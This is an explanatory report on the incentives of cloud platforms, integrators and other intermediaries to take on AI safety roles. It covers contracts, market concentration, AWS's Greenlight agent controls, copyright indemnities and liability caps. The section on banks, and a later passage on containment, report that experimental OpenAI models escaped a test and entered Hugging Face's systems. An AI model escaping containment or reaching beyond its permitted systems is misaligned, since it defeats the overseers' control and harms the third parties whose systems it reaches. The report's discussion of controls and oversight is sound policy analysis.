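# Why cloud providers, integrators and other intermediaries would or would not take on AI safety roles

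## The firms between developers and deployers, and the safety tasks open to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A handful of companies, called developers, train these models and set the terms for releasing them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Deployers are organisations, such as banks, tax offices and hospitals, that use a model in their own work or offer it to the public. Many deployers never deal with a developer directly. They choose a model from a cloud company's catalogue, pay a consultancy to build a system around one, or, quite often, do both. The firms between developers and deployers, such as these cloud companies and consultancies, are called intermediaries.

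Whether such firms have reason to accept a safety role is an open question in AI governance. A safety role here means a continuing task that lowers the risk of harm from a model, such as checking who the customers are, watching for misuse, refusing service or reporting what went wrong. The question arises because knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain from developer to user. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study with funding from Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while users know their own purpose well but may know nothing of the failures. A firm in the middle may know about both or neither, depending on details of its contracts and operations that are easiest to follow in a single case.

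### One patient's question

Suppose a patient asks the chatbot on a hospital's website whether the redness around her stitches is normal. Although the hospital is hypothetical, the contracts further down the chain are real.

The hospital is the deployer. It has paid an integrator (a consultancy or software firm that builds models into clients' systems) to make the chatbot. Their ordinary services contract covers many consequential choices: which model to use, what standing instructions accompany every question, which patient records the chatbot may look up, and when it stops and calls a nurse. After launch, the hospital's staff may take over those settings, or the integrator may keep managing them under a maintenance deal.

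The integrator's software passes the question to a model-serving platform, a cloud service that offers models from several developers through one account and interface, such as Amazon's Bedrock or Microsoft's Foundry. The hospital's obligations depend on who opens that account. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, published by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reproduces the terms for Anthropic's model Claude. The contract is between Anthropic and whichever organisation accepts those terms. That organisation owes the fees, is responsible for all activity under its account, and may build products on Claude for its own users. So if the integrator opened the account, the hospital has a contract with the integrator but none with Anthropic. If the hospital opened it, the hospital has agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

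Nor is the firm that sells a model always the firm that runs it.

| Model and platform | Seller | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic | AWS |
| Qwen, from Alibaba, on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines or its own |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, as a first-party service | Microsoft |

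On Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither the customers' prompts nor the logs. On Foundry, Anthropic operates the service under both hosting options, according to its set-up guide, *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. But Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that charges for Claude appear on the customer's Azure bill and count towards any sum the customer has committed to spend with Microsoft, so a hospital's finance office could mistake Microsoft for the supplier. Compliance officers are less likely to make that mistake. InfoQ (2026) quoted an engineer, Gregor Beuster, who expected Anthropic's role as operator to bother German companies and added that OpenAI's models, "being Azure native are much easier to get approved".

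On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude, and Anthropic, which wrote the usage policy, cannot see the prompts that might breach it. AWS partly fills this gap. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it reserves the right to run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's, and for certain models it stores inputs and outputs for this purpose. On Foundry, Anthropic's own safety systems flag content and Anthropic reviews it. Two hospitals could therefore use the same model for the same purpose but be monitored by different firms, with no sign of this in the chatbot's behaviour.

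On the Foundry platform, customers choose the model version, the hosting option, the region and which of their staff have access. But where both hosting options exist, the default is to run the model on Microsoft's machines, and many customers probably accept the default without thinking about it.

The compute provider, one layer below the platform, rents out the chips and data centres on which models run. It is often the same company as the platform. When Anthropic arranges its own infrastructure, though, the hospital has no contract with the owner of the chips. The hospital could still lose its chatbot if that owner cut off service, because Anthropic's terms for Bedrock let Anthropic suspend a customer's access when one of its vendors stops providing something the service needs.

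Anthropic, the developer, trains the model, writes the usage policy, may ask customers to prove who they are and what they are doing, and may suspend those who break the rules. The customer must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose and whether a person should review them, and must warn its own users not to rely on factual claims without checking. Each side's liability is capped at twelve months' fees, except for indemnities (promises to cover the other party's loss if a stated event occurs). AWS also holds its customers responsible for what they put into Bedrock and what comes out. Both companies therefore leave the question about the stitches to the hospital, which may have assumed the integrator was dealing with it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) calls this pattern diffused responsibility, in which no one is fully accountable for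 the result and each participant can plausibly blame another.

### Other kinds of middleman

The hospital's chain had an integrator, a platform and a compute provider in it. Other chains have more.

Resellers buy access to a model and sell it on, usually inside a package of their own. Routers, such as OpenRouter, give customers one connection and forward each request to one of several model services, perhaps the cheapest or the fastest. Both add a layer between the model and its users, and with each layer the firm supplying the model knows less about who sent a request. Anthropic's terms forbid resale without its approval.

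Hugging Face, the largest host of downloadable models, stores files that people can copy and run on machines of their choosing. Unlike a platform, a host has no continuing involvement in how a model is used after the download, so it has to do whatever it can for safety beforehand, through the models it lists, the documentation it requires and the people it gives access. The same model can be available from both a platform and a host. AWS sells access to Qwen on Bedrock and refers its customers to Hugging Face for the licences, so a hospital could get Qwen from either, with different firms involved afterwards.

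Integrators range from tiny software shops to IBM, which in August 2026, as Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) record in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, was building OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use with clients. They stand closest to the actual use. (The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. Reed and colleagues give the name "deployer" to the firm that adapts a model, which here is the integrator, and the law has definitions of its own.)

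These categories overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out compute, run model-serving platforms, build their own models and own parts of the developers whose models they carry. Cen and colleagues include all three among the 36 major model providers from which they began their search. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI, in turn, committed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. When Microsoft checks on OpenAI as a customer, it is therefore checking on a company that it partly owns, competes with and relies on for revenue.

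### What an intermediary could do

The standard list of tasks comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, who argue that compute providers should carry legal obligations as go-betweens for regulators. They set out four capacities:

- **Securing**: protecting models, related intellectual property and confidential data against theft and attack, by physical and digital means.
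- **Keeping records**: collecting and retaining high-level information on who the customers are and how much computing they use, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards. No active checking is involved, and providers already hold much of this for billing.
- **Verifying**: actively confirming a customer's identity, or that a customer is doing what it declared, for example that it is training several small models and not one very large one.
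- **Enforcing**: limiting or refusing service to customers who break a rule, whether the rule is the state's or the provider's own.

Heim and colleagues compare the four tasks to those of airlines, which governments require to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to carry some people. Banks do much the same under anti-money-laundering rules, where the identity check is called know-your-customer. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as separate from these tasks, because a firm may hold information for years and hand it over only on a warrant.

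Heim and colleagues' scheme covers firms that rent out raw computing power to the few customers big enough to build or run frontier models. Their definition excludes services that offer a ready-made model, although they note that the same capacities could help there if governments wanted to regulate such services. The list would therefore need some adapting to fit Bedrock, and more to fit a consultancy.

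The other limit is that these capacities mostly concern who gets the service and whether they obey the rules. That focus suits worries about criminals or secretive developers, but it does little when a legitimate hospital, which would pass every identity check, deploys a badly built chatbot. Three further tasks cover that kind of case.

One task is configuring safeguards, which includes choosing the filters, the limits on what the chatbot may look up, and the point at which a nurse takes over. Someone has to fit these to the setting, because a developer's general-purpose caution may not suit it. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a shop whose customer-service bot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products because the underlying model treats the topic as off limits.

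Another task is passing safety information upstream and downstream. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses one company's voice-to-text model to write up consultations and another company's model to check patient records for signs of sepsis. The voice-to-text company releases an update that improves performance overall but makes the model worse at a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The resulting errors in the records lead the sepsis model to misjudge who is at risk, and doctors respond late. Several hospitals drop the sepsis company, which has no idea what happened. In one version, an independent supplier of the records system connects to both models. It controls neither, but it can observe changes in the voice-to-text model and the clinical effects of the sepsis model, so it could raise the alarm. Hopkins and colleagues add that it would need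 incentives, tools and cooperation from the others involved to do this.

The last task is reporting incidents to the developer, other customers or an authority. This overlaps with passing on information, but it happens after harm or a near miss and usually involves admitting something.

The table sorts the seven tasks by which firms are naturally positioned in the chain to take them on, not by what each firm can technically observe.

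| Task | In the hospital's case | Firms with an opening |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Guarding the model's files and the patients' conversations | Compute providers, platforms, integrators |
| Keeping records | Logging which account used which model, when and how much | Compute providers, platforms, resellers, routers |
| Verifying | Confirming that the account belongs to a real hospital | Compute providers, platforms, resellers, routers |
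| Enforcing | Slowing or cutting off an account; withdrawing a model from a catalogue | Compute providers, platforms, resellers, routers, hosts |
| Configuring safeguards | Setting filters and the handover to a nurse | Integrators; platforms through their defaults |
| Passing on safety information | Warning the hospital that a new version behaves differently | Integrators, platforms, resellers, routers, hosts |
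| Reporting incidents | Telling the developer that the chatbot gave dangerous advice | All, with integrators probably the first to hear |

### How concentrated the middle is

A safety role matters more at a firm that handles a lot of traffic. Cen and colleagues provide the best public evidence on which firms do. They ran monthly Google searches, starting from November 2022, for news of deals and partnerships involving the 36 model providers, and had a language model extract every relationship it found in the results. This yielded over 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For analysis, they cut the set to 4,520 organisations with 37,472 links among them.

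Google has the most links (1,345), ahead of Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, with Amazon sixth on 522. Google and Microsoft also rank highest when only links in which one organisation supplies another are counted. The top fifteen on that measure include Snowflake, Hugging Face, IBM, Together AI and Databricks, whose business is wholly or partly to supply other people's models or build with them. The best-connected tenth of companies hold about 80% of the links between companies. Concentration has risen since late 2023, even as more firms have joined the network.

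To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues sorted the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's ties to neighbours outside its own cluster. Google leads again with 574, followed by OpenAI (496) and Microsoft (459). They conclude that the network is sensitive to the failure of these few organisations. When they count only links that concern models, OpenAI has 213 outside ties, Google 177 and Anthropic 168, while Microsoft has 71 and Amazon drops out of the top ten. On this measure, the chokepoints in the supply of models are mainly the developers themselves, with the cloud providers some way behind. This slightly weakens the argument that cloud providers should be in charge of safety because everything passes through them.

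I would not lean on any of this too hard, is what a careful reader of the data should probably think.

A count of links shows which firms are well connected, but not whether customers could switch if one of them failed, and it gives a small partnership the same weight as a very large supply contract. Cen and colleagues think weighting by revenue would probably reveal more concentration. The extraction seems sound. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, they found 45 correct in every field and one with the wrong status, and they could not check the sources for the other four.

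Coverage is the bigger problem. The searches were in English, from San Francisco, and began with model providers, so the data are most detailed for those companies. Press releases can overstate a deal, and private contracts don't appear in the data. An agreement between a hospital and a mid-sized integrator, for example, is rarely announced. The map therefore covers the top of the chain well but has little detail on the end where patients use chatbots.

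### Four ideas from economics

Much of the argument over intermediaries relies on a few economic terms. An **externality** is a cost or benefit of a firm's decision that falls on people outside the transaction. In the sepsis case, the voice-to-text company improved its product and kept its customers, while the error harmed patients and the sepsis company.

**Free-riding** means benefiting from protection while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose tracing a ring of fraudulent customers costs 5, and the published findings are worth 2 to each of four platforms. Together, the platforms would gain 8 at a cost of 5. But a platform that paid alone would lose 3 overall while its rivals gained 2 each, so all four wait for another to pay.

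A **coordination failure** is an outcome that is worse for every firm than an available alternative, but persists because no firm gains by changing course alone. Suppose a common format for incident reports costs each of the four platforms 1 to adopt and brings each of them 3, but only once all have adopted it. Each is 2 better off if all switch, but a platform that switches alone loses 1, so none goes first. Once everyone uses the format, no platform wants to leave, whereas with free-riding each is always tempted to let others pay for investigations. A credible promise that the others will follow may therefore be enough to get the format adopted, but it would not be enough to get the investigations funded.

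In a **hub-and-spoke network**, many firms connect to one central firm or body and little to each other. If two hundred hospitals buy through one platform and don't share information with each other, a single warning or mistake can still reach all of them through the platform. The real market is messier, since about 55% of the links in Cen and colleagues' data run between clusters, which suggests several large hubs with many ties among them.

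There are roughly three views on what to expect of these firms. Some people think safety work pays for itself, because customers prefer suppliers they trust and accidents cost intermediaries money. Others expect intermediaries to do too little on their own, since much of the harm falls on outsiders and a firm that spends more on safety than its rivals bears the extra cost alone. Still others think intermediaries should not police developers or users, because they have a stake in the developers and see only part of how people use the models.

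## The view that safety work pays for itself

The commercial argument for safety work is that customers will buy more from a cloud provider if they trust AI agents. An agent is a model that can act through other software, for example by changing bookings, moving money or editing records. A company that cannot predict what its agent will do keeps it on minor jobs, which use little of the computing that the provider sells. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told the firm's annual conference in December 2026 that customers without that trust are "only going to ever use them for small, constrained tasks", according to an AFP report in The Standard. If he is right, a provider that makes agents controllable will sell more of its other services, and so has a reason to do safety work even where no law requires it.

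### What distrust may cost in sales

Garman's colleagues make similar arguments. Byron Cook, a senior scientist at Amazon, said in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (2026) that a lack of trust often keeps AI tools out of live use. Julia White, AWS's marketing chief, said in Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles* (2026) that even after launch, companies keep staff on to review and approve the actions they had meant to automate, which reduces the savings.

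Shawn Bice, an AWS vice-president, expects safety and trust to weigh heavily in "where customers build and deploy their AI applications", according to IT Brew's *AI agents in the tech stack need a diversity of management tactics*. That would make safety a factor in which cloud wins business, which matters to Amazon because AWS is growing more slowly than its rivals. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS's sales rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AWS's operating profit was $17.8 billion, more than 60% of the whole company's. The Standard noted that Microsoft's Azure grew by 48% in the same quarter and Google Cloud more than doubled. At Azure's growth rate, AWS would have sold almost $3 billion more in those three months.

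Most of the people describing this distrust have something to sell, so evidence from other sources counts for more. Jack Gold, an independent analyst, told AFP that many AWS customers were holding back on large deployments because of security and cost. Banks are also useful evidence because they have money to spend and a lot to lose. In Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, Reuters reported that several banks had restricted what their own agents could reach and how long they could run after experimental OpenAI models escaped a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the model host. A single anonymous source described a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the newest models, but according to the same report, every major US bank already uses agents.

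Other figures suggest that customers buy AI before worrying about how to control it. In a 2026 survey by SAP LeanIX, cited by Expansión, 98% of organisations had deployed agents or planned to, but only 17% could see how the agents performed and whether they followed the rules. SAP LeanIX sells software for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large gap. Amazon says that Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose nearly sevenfold in a year.

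None of this refutes Garman, because spending might have risen tenfold if customers had trusted agents more. But distrust seems to be slowing a very fast-growing business rather than blocking it. Nobody has published an estimate of the sales lost to distrust alone, and it would be hard to separate them from the sales lost to high prices. Garman himself told customers that unpredictable costs can stop them from ever deploying an agent, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

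### Amazon's public position

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed a more measured approach. Amazon said nothing for several days. Then, in a statement reported in The Straits Times' *Amazon enters AI safety fray, calls for "rigorous testing," safeguards*, it said there was no need to choose between progress and safety. It said developers should release models when they are "ready and safe to use", after rigorous testing, and did not ask for a slowdown.

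Garman explained this position in more detail in a blog post on 23 November, which Reuters summarised for CNA. He argued against relying on a "kill switch" to stop an AI system that has gone wrong. Drivers have an emergency brake but depend on the ordinary brakes and the steering, and he wants AI systems to be built the same way, with controls that work whichever model they run. An agent should have at most the permissions of the person it works for, and often far fewer. He also wrote that "trust isn't built by making promises about our intentions". TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026) quotes his view that "the hype is making us worse at risk management", and notes that the post came out days before AWS's sales conference. The product that fits the post's argument went on show eight days after the post.

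Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer that customers keep asking him who decides what an agent may do and how they can see what it has done. But when the interviewer asked what Amazon gains from its safety partnerships with other AI companies, he said the business impact was "less of what we're aiming for than the societal impact". He added that the industry and Western allies should "not overly constrain model production", which a company that sells access to models would also want.

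In the September statement, Amazon said of the development of AI that "there are risks if that doesn't happen collectively". This fits poorly with the view that safety work pays for itself, because a firm that profited from its own safety work would have little need to wait for others. Perhaps Amazon thinks that controls on agents pay for themselves but restraint over new models does not. That would be consistent with the statement, but it would limit the commercial case to the controls.

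### How Greenlight works

Greenlight, which AWS released as a preview on 1 December 2026, is based on automated reasoning, a branch of computer science. Automated reasoning uses logic to establish whether a statement holds in every case that a description of the system allows, whereas an ordinary software test tries only some cases. AWS has used it for over a decade, for instance to check whether a customer's stored files are open to the internet.

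Garman's example was an airline such as Delta, whose agent has to change a family's booking while keeping parents and children on the same flight. The airline would give Greenlight its procedures, its security standards and a log of the agent's past actions. A language model drafts rules from these, and Greenlight translates them into logic. It then looks for rules that contradict each other and for any way the agent could reach something off limits, and displays any sequence of actions that would break a rule. Before approving a rule, staff can see which of the agent's past actions it would have blocked. After that, a checkpoint outside the agent checks each action against the rules. It would refuse to let the agent put the mother on the morning flight and the children on the evening one, however good the agent's reasons seemed.

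The checkpoint's position matters most here because an agent cannot edit a rule that other software enforces, though it can ignore an instruction in its prompt. Greenlight also denies the agent every tool and network address until the customer allows it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

In his keynote, Garman used a calculation to explain why a company would pay for this. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, its chance of finishing a 1,000-step job without a mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Garman gave the figure as about 35%, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. At an error rate of 0.01%, the chance rises to about 90%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the job. The second assumption is harsh, since agents sometimes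 notice a mistake and go back. Still, the calculation shows why small improvements in reliability could be worth a great deal to a firm that wants agents to do long jobs alone.

How much of that improvement Greenlight delivers depends on what share of the mistakes a rule can describe. An agent that moves the whole family together to the wrong day, for example, has still obeyed the rule about families. If the rules caught half of the errors, and the agent then found a permitted way to finish, the chance of a clean run would be about 61%. Bice said in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026) that the proof covers only the policies and the system that the customer has specified, and that each customer must decide which outcomes matter. He called agent safety a responsibility that AWS shares with its customers, and Greenlight one tool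 among several.

AWS keeps adding such tools. In December 2025 it launched a simpler way to set rules for agents, and at the 2026 conference it added a service that gives every agent its own verifiable identity. Competitors offer similar tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, which can halt one request or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials its agents need. If every large platform ends up with comparable controls, none will win customers with them. The controls would then be a cost of staying in the market, which is worse for Amazon's margins but arguably better for safety, because a platform without them would lose business.

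Cloud providers can also profit from controls in a less welcome way, by making them work best on their own clouds. TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) reports that Omdia, a research firm, found that 73% of organisations prefer their cloud provider's security features, and that only 8% use a single provider. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that big companies will have agents on several clouds and need to govern them as one environment, a problem she thinks the industry hasn't fully solved. A provider earns more if the customer solves it by moving everything to its cloud. She also warned that when the same firm supplies the infrastructure and the controls, customers need an independent way to test that the controls work.

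### Other ways safety work can earn money

Stolen accounts give a platform a direct reason to monitor its customers' traffic. Thieves who obtain a company's cloud credentials can run expensive models on its account, and Sysdig, a cloud-security firm, estimated in 2024 that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. The charges fall first on the customer, so the platform nominally gains a sale, but it also faces disputed invoices and an angry client, and the theft ties up its scarce chips.

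Cloud providers don't charge for much of this protection. CJ Moses, then Amazon's chief information security officer, said in TechTarget's *Amazon CISO discusses the company's cautious approach to AI* (2024) that the best security is the kind customers "don't know about and don't have to pay for". In one year, an internal Amazon system blocked about 24 billion attempts to list the names of customers' storage areas. On his account, Amazon gets its return through its main product, because a cloud service that leaks data is worth little.

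A safeguard that is free and on by default reaches even careless customers, while a paid extra goes mostly to firms that already worry about safety. AWS had not published a price for Greenlight at launch, according to ENTER.CO's *AWS Greenlight*, so it isn't yet clear which kind it will be.

Integrators charge for their time, and rules for agents take time to write. Legal and finance departments may make conflicting demands. Bice declined to estimate what it costs a company to turn its policies into rules, and said that people have to settle the conflicts that Greenlight finds. AWS talks of drafting rules in minutes or hours, but getting two departments to agree on them could take weeks of a consultant's time. Firms planning to use Greenlight include Accenture, PwC and smaller integrators such as Caylent and Presidio. What they earn from safety work is hard to establish. Accenture reported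 about $5.9 billion of new business in advanced AI for its 2025 financial year, but didn't say how much of it was governance. Integrators also have an incentive to sell more rules than a client needs, though little incentive to include any the client doesn't want.

Regulated clients may be the best customers for this work, because they have to show their regulators what a system did. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants Greenlight to check its agents against thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, and to record the reasons for each decision. A provider may lose the sale to a client like that if its controls don't produce records.

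Insurance could give platforms a financial reason to do safety work. Cyber insurers already ask customers about their security controls and act on the answers. In 2022 Travelers asked a US court to void the policy of a manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and the manufacturer agreed to give up the cover. Since 2021 Google Cloud has let customers use its tool to measure their security settings and share the results with partner insurers, who use them when they offer cover. If insurers also assessed the controls on AI agents, a platform with good controls could advertise lower premiums.

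The market for AI insurance is young, and some insurers are backing away from it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers set prices from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. Since 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has combined a safety standard, audits and insurance for agents. But premium savings big enough to make a hospital switch platforms are still hypothetical.

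### Copyright indemnities

The best existing test of the commercial view is copyright risk, some of which these companies have already agreed to take on. In 2023, businesses worried that a model might reproduce copyrighted text or code and that the owner would sue them for using it. Within about three months, the three largest cloud providers each promised to cover some of that loss.

| Provider | Loss it accepted in 2023 | What the customer has to do |
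|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copyright claims over its Copilot assistants and, from November, over OpenAI's models on Azure | Keep filters on and not try to infringe; on Azure, also instruct the model to avoid infringement, test for copied material and keep the results |
| Google | Claims over the data Google used for training, and claims over what its own AI services produce | For output, not infringe on purpose and not disable or ignore tools such as filters and source citations |
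| Amazon | Intellectual-property claims over what its own AI services produce | Keep filters on, follow instructions and not use output it should know to be infringing |

Microsoft's promise is the most informative for intermediaries because Microsoft accepted losses that might result from the choices of OpenAI, which trained the models. Amazon's promise covers its own models, which at that time were a family called Titan. A customer who runs Claude on Bedrock relies on a separate indemnity from Anthropic. So a platform seems more willing to carry a risk when it sells the model as its own, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models but AWS does not with Claude.

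The conditions attached to the cover matter more for safety than the money does. A customer that switches off the filter may lose its cover, so most customers keep it on without the provider having to inspect them. Microsoft's Azure terms go furthest, because they require the customer to test its own product and keep a report to show if a claim arrives. Providers that set such terms are in effect performing a safety role by contract, without any order from a regulator.

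Providers could price the risk for several reasons. The loss would fall on the buyer, who knew about the risk before signing and could refuse to buy. Courts can put a dollar value on the loss. US law limits statutory damages to $150,000 per work even for wilful infringement, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors about $3,000 a book to settle claims over pirated copies. The provider also has some control over the cause, since a filter can compare output with known text. One customer's lawsuit doesn't usually lead to many others, so a large company can spread the cost. It probably also helped that the prominent copyright suits of 2023 targeted developers rather than their business customers, which made the promise cheap.

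Few other harms from AI are like this. If the chatbot from the earlier example tells a patient that an infected wound is normal, the outcome depends on her condition and on how the hospital set up the handover to a nurse, and the platform knows neither. A flaw that let criminals misuse every customer's agents in the same week would be worse for an indemnifier, because all the claims would arrive together. Microsoft's promise and the other two don't cover harms like these.

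In the copyright case, the author whose text a model copies is not a party to the sale. Her loss worried Microsoft's customers only because copyright law gave her the right to sue them. The indemnities therefore show that companies will pay to prevent harm to outsiders when the law makes customers liable for it. They are much weaker evidence that companies will pay to prevent harm for which customers are not liable.

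### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

The controls on sale enforce rules that the customer sets, so they protect other people only if those rules do. When AWS launched its earlier rule-setting tool, Amazon illustrated it with a rule that blocks any refund above $1,000, which protects the money of the business using the tool. Greenlight also enforces whatever rules the customer approves. A bank can use it to stop its agent from leaking account details, which helps people who never chose AWS. But a fraudster whose agent writes convincing letters to pensioners could approve rules that allow those letters, and Greenlight would enforce those rules.

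Its default settings protect outsiders more than its rules do. An agent that cannot reach unlisted network addresses cannot break into the computers behind them, so a company that leaves the list short protects others as well as itself. This kind of containment failed when OpenAI's models escaped into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But the customer decides which addresses to list, and the protection depends on how well the containment works.

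Customers tend not to buy safety measures aimed at outsiders, such as guardrails on frontier models. HKU SPACE's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* reproduces a post that gives the guardrails' most important purpose as keeping adversaries from using the models for deep research into software flaws. An honest customer gains nothing directly from that and may find its own security work blocked. The seller benefits by being able to offer the model at all, which was at stake when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an episode in which Amazon played a part. The developer may set the terms when stronger models go only to customers who pass a check. For example, customers get access to Mythos 5.2, Claude Fable 5.2's less widely available sibling, through Anthropic's own verification programmes.

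AWS does some unpaid work for outsiders. Moses said its staff noticed a sophisticated group of attackers targeting a multinational fast-food chain that was not a customer, and warned the chain. The warning cost little once AWS had the information, and a company helped this way may become a customer. The chain benefited, but AWS got the information by watching its own network, so the case does not show how much AWS would spend on outsiders if such information were expensive to get.

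Supporters of the commercial view can fairly reply that the same control often serves both paying customers and other people affected. The records that let a bank trace its agent's mistake also help the person whose account the agent emptied. Microsoft's pursuit of a group it calls Storm-2139 is a strong example. The group stole customers' keys to OpenAI's models on Azure, got around the safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft sued in late 2024. Closing the stolen accounts protected both paying customers and the people in the images.

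The law can make more safety work pay for itself. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could buy a full-price ticket and later claim part of the money back as a bereavement discount. The airline refused to pay, so he took it to a tribunal and won. PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations* uses the case to explain why a business would want its chatbot's answers checked. Because the airline had to cover the traveller's loss, a tool that prevents such answers now saves the airline money.

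The strength of this reply therefore depends on how often harm to others also harms the customer. This probably happens often when a well-known company causes an accident with identifiable victims. It happens much less when victims cannot tell which agent hurt them, and hardly at all when the customer is the one doing the harm. Even where the customer shares much of the harm, it will pay for protection only up to the value of its own losses, which is the starting point for those who expect too little voluntary safety work. For example, a rule that an airline's agent must never refuse a refund the fare conditions allow would be as easy to write as the rule that stops large refunds. But the airline has much less reason to write it unless enough travellers complain or sue.

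## The view that intermediaries will do too little on their own

The argument that intermediaries will underinvest in safety assumes only that they count their own gains and losses and leave out other people's, not that they are greedy or careless. Such a firm pays for a safety measure when the harm it would otherwise bear plus the business it gains exceeds the cost of the measure plus the business it loses.

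Suppose a platform could spend $1 million a year on monitoring for misuse, and that this would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 3%. On average, the monitoring would prevent $2 million of harm a year, twice what it costs. But if the platform would bear only 10% of the loss from an accident, it would save itself just $0.2 million. To break even, it would need another $0.8 million in benefits, such as profit from new customers or avoided fines. If the monitoring also drove away customers who bring in $0.3 million in profit, the gap would grow to $1.1 million. If it had no effect on sales, the platform would have to bear half of the loss to break even.

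Matt Garman, in arguing for controllable agents, in effect claims that new business can fill this gap. The history of car safety gives some reason to doubt this. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recounts that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive edge from the campaign. Henry Ford II reportedly complained of the executive behind it, "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". A seat belt protects the person who pays for it, so it should be easier to sell than a measure that protects strangers. But one campaign from the 1950s can't settle the question. Arbel also defends Volvo, which effectively gave its three-point belt to the whole industry in 1959, when competitors thought this foolish.

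The 10% in the example is made up. A real firm's share of the loss depends on the law, its reputation and its contracts.

### How contracts divide the loss

The standard AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) takes effect when a customer clicks "I Accept" or starts using a service. AWS provides its services "as is" and does not promise that they will be free of errors or fit for a particular purpose. Neither side is liable to the other for lost profits or indirect losses. For other losses, AWS owes at most what the customer paid in the previous twelve months for the service that caused the loss.

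Suppose the hospital with the chatbot pays AWS $200,000 a year to use a model that AWS itself sells. If a fault in the service cost the hospital $100 million, AWS would owe it no more than $200,000, or 0.2% of the loss. Cutting the chance of that accident by two percentage points would cost $1 million and save AWS $4,000 a year in expected payments to the hospital.

The total cap grows with the number of customers harmed. If the same $100 million loss fell evenly on a hundred hospitals, each paying AWS $200,000, AWS could owe up to $20 million, although the terms would probably exclude much of the loss as indirect. A platform with these terms therefore has more reason to worry about a fault that moderately harms many customers than about one that ruins a single customer.

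The patient with the stitches never accepted the agreement, so the cap does not bind her, and she could try to sue AWS directly. But the customer promises to cover AWS's losses from outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the service, as far as the law allows, including lawyers' fees and the time AWS's staff spend answering subpoenas. The cap does not apply to this promise, so the hospital could owe AWS far more than AWS could owe the hospital over a faulty service. The agreement commits AWS to defending customers only against intellectual property claims.

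The hospital's promise is worth only what the hospital can pay, the law forbids firms to cap some kinds of liability, and no clause protects AWS from bad publicity. AWS's actual share of a serious loss is therefore probably well above 0.2%, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

Firms closer to the customer use similar clauses. A lawyer warns in Business Law Today that cloud vendors who rent their hosting from a company such as Amazon often disclaim liability for what the host does, saying they have little control over it. Some also link to separate AI terms that disclaim responsibility for the product's AI features and their output. But the article adds that standard cloud contracts have become fairer to customers over the years.

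Integrators' contracts are harder to find. Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, has one from Verticomm, an IT-services firm, that limits damages to the fees paid for the specific service at fault, excluding licences and hardware. Under those terms, an integrator that charged $300,000 for a chatbot, including $100,000 for licences, would owe at most $200,000. This is only one clause from one firm, and other integrators, such as Accenture, may agree to different terms.

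However, a cap doesn't necessarily reduce safety. A hospital that knows it will bear the loss has a reason to pay its supplier to prevent it, and the supplier gets its missing $0.8 million through the price. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) proves a version of this in a mathematical model of a developer and the firms that use its product. In the model, if a regulator moves part of an existing liability from those firms to the developer, the developer raises its fee to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes.

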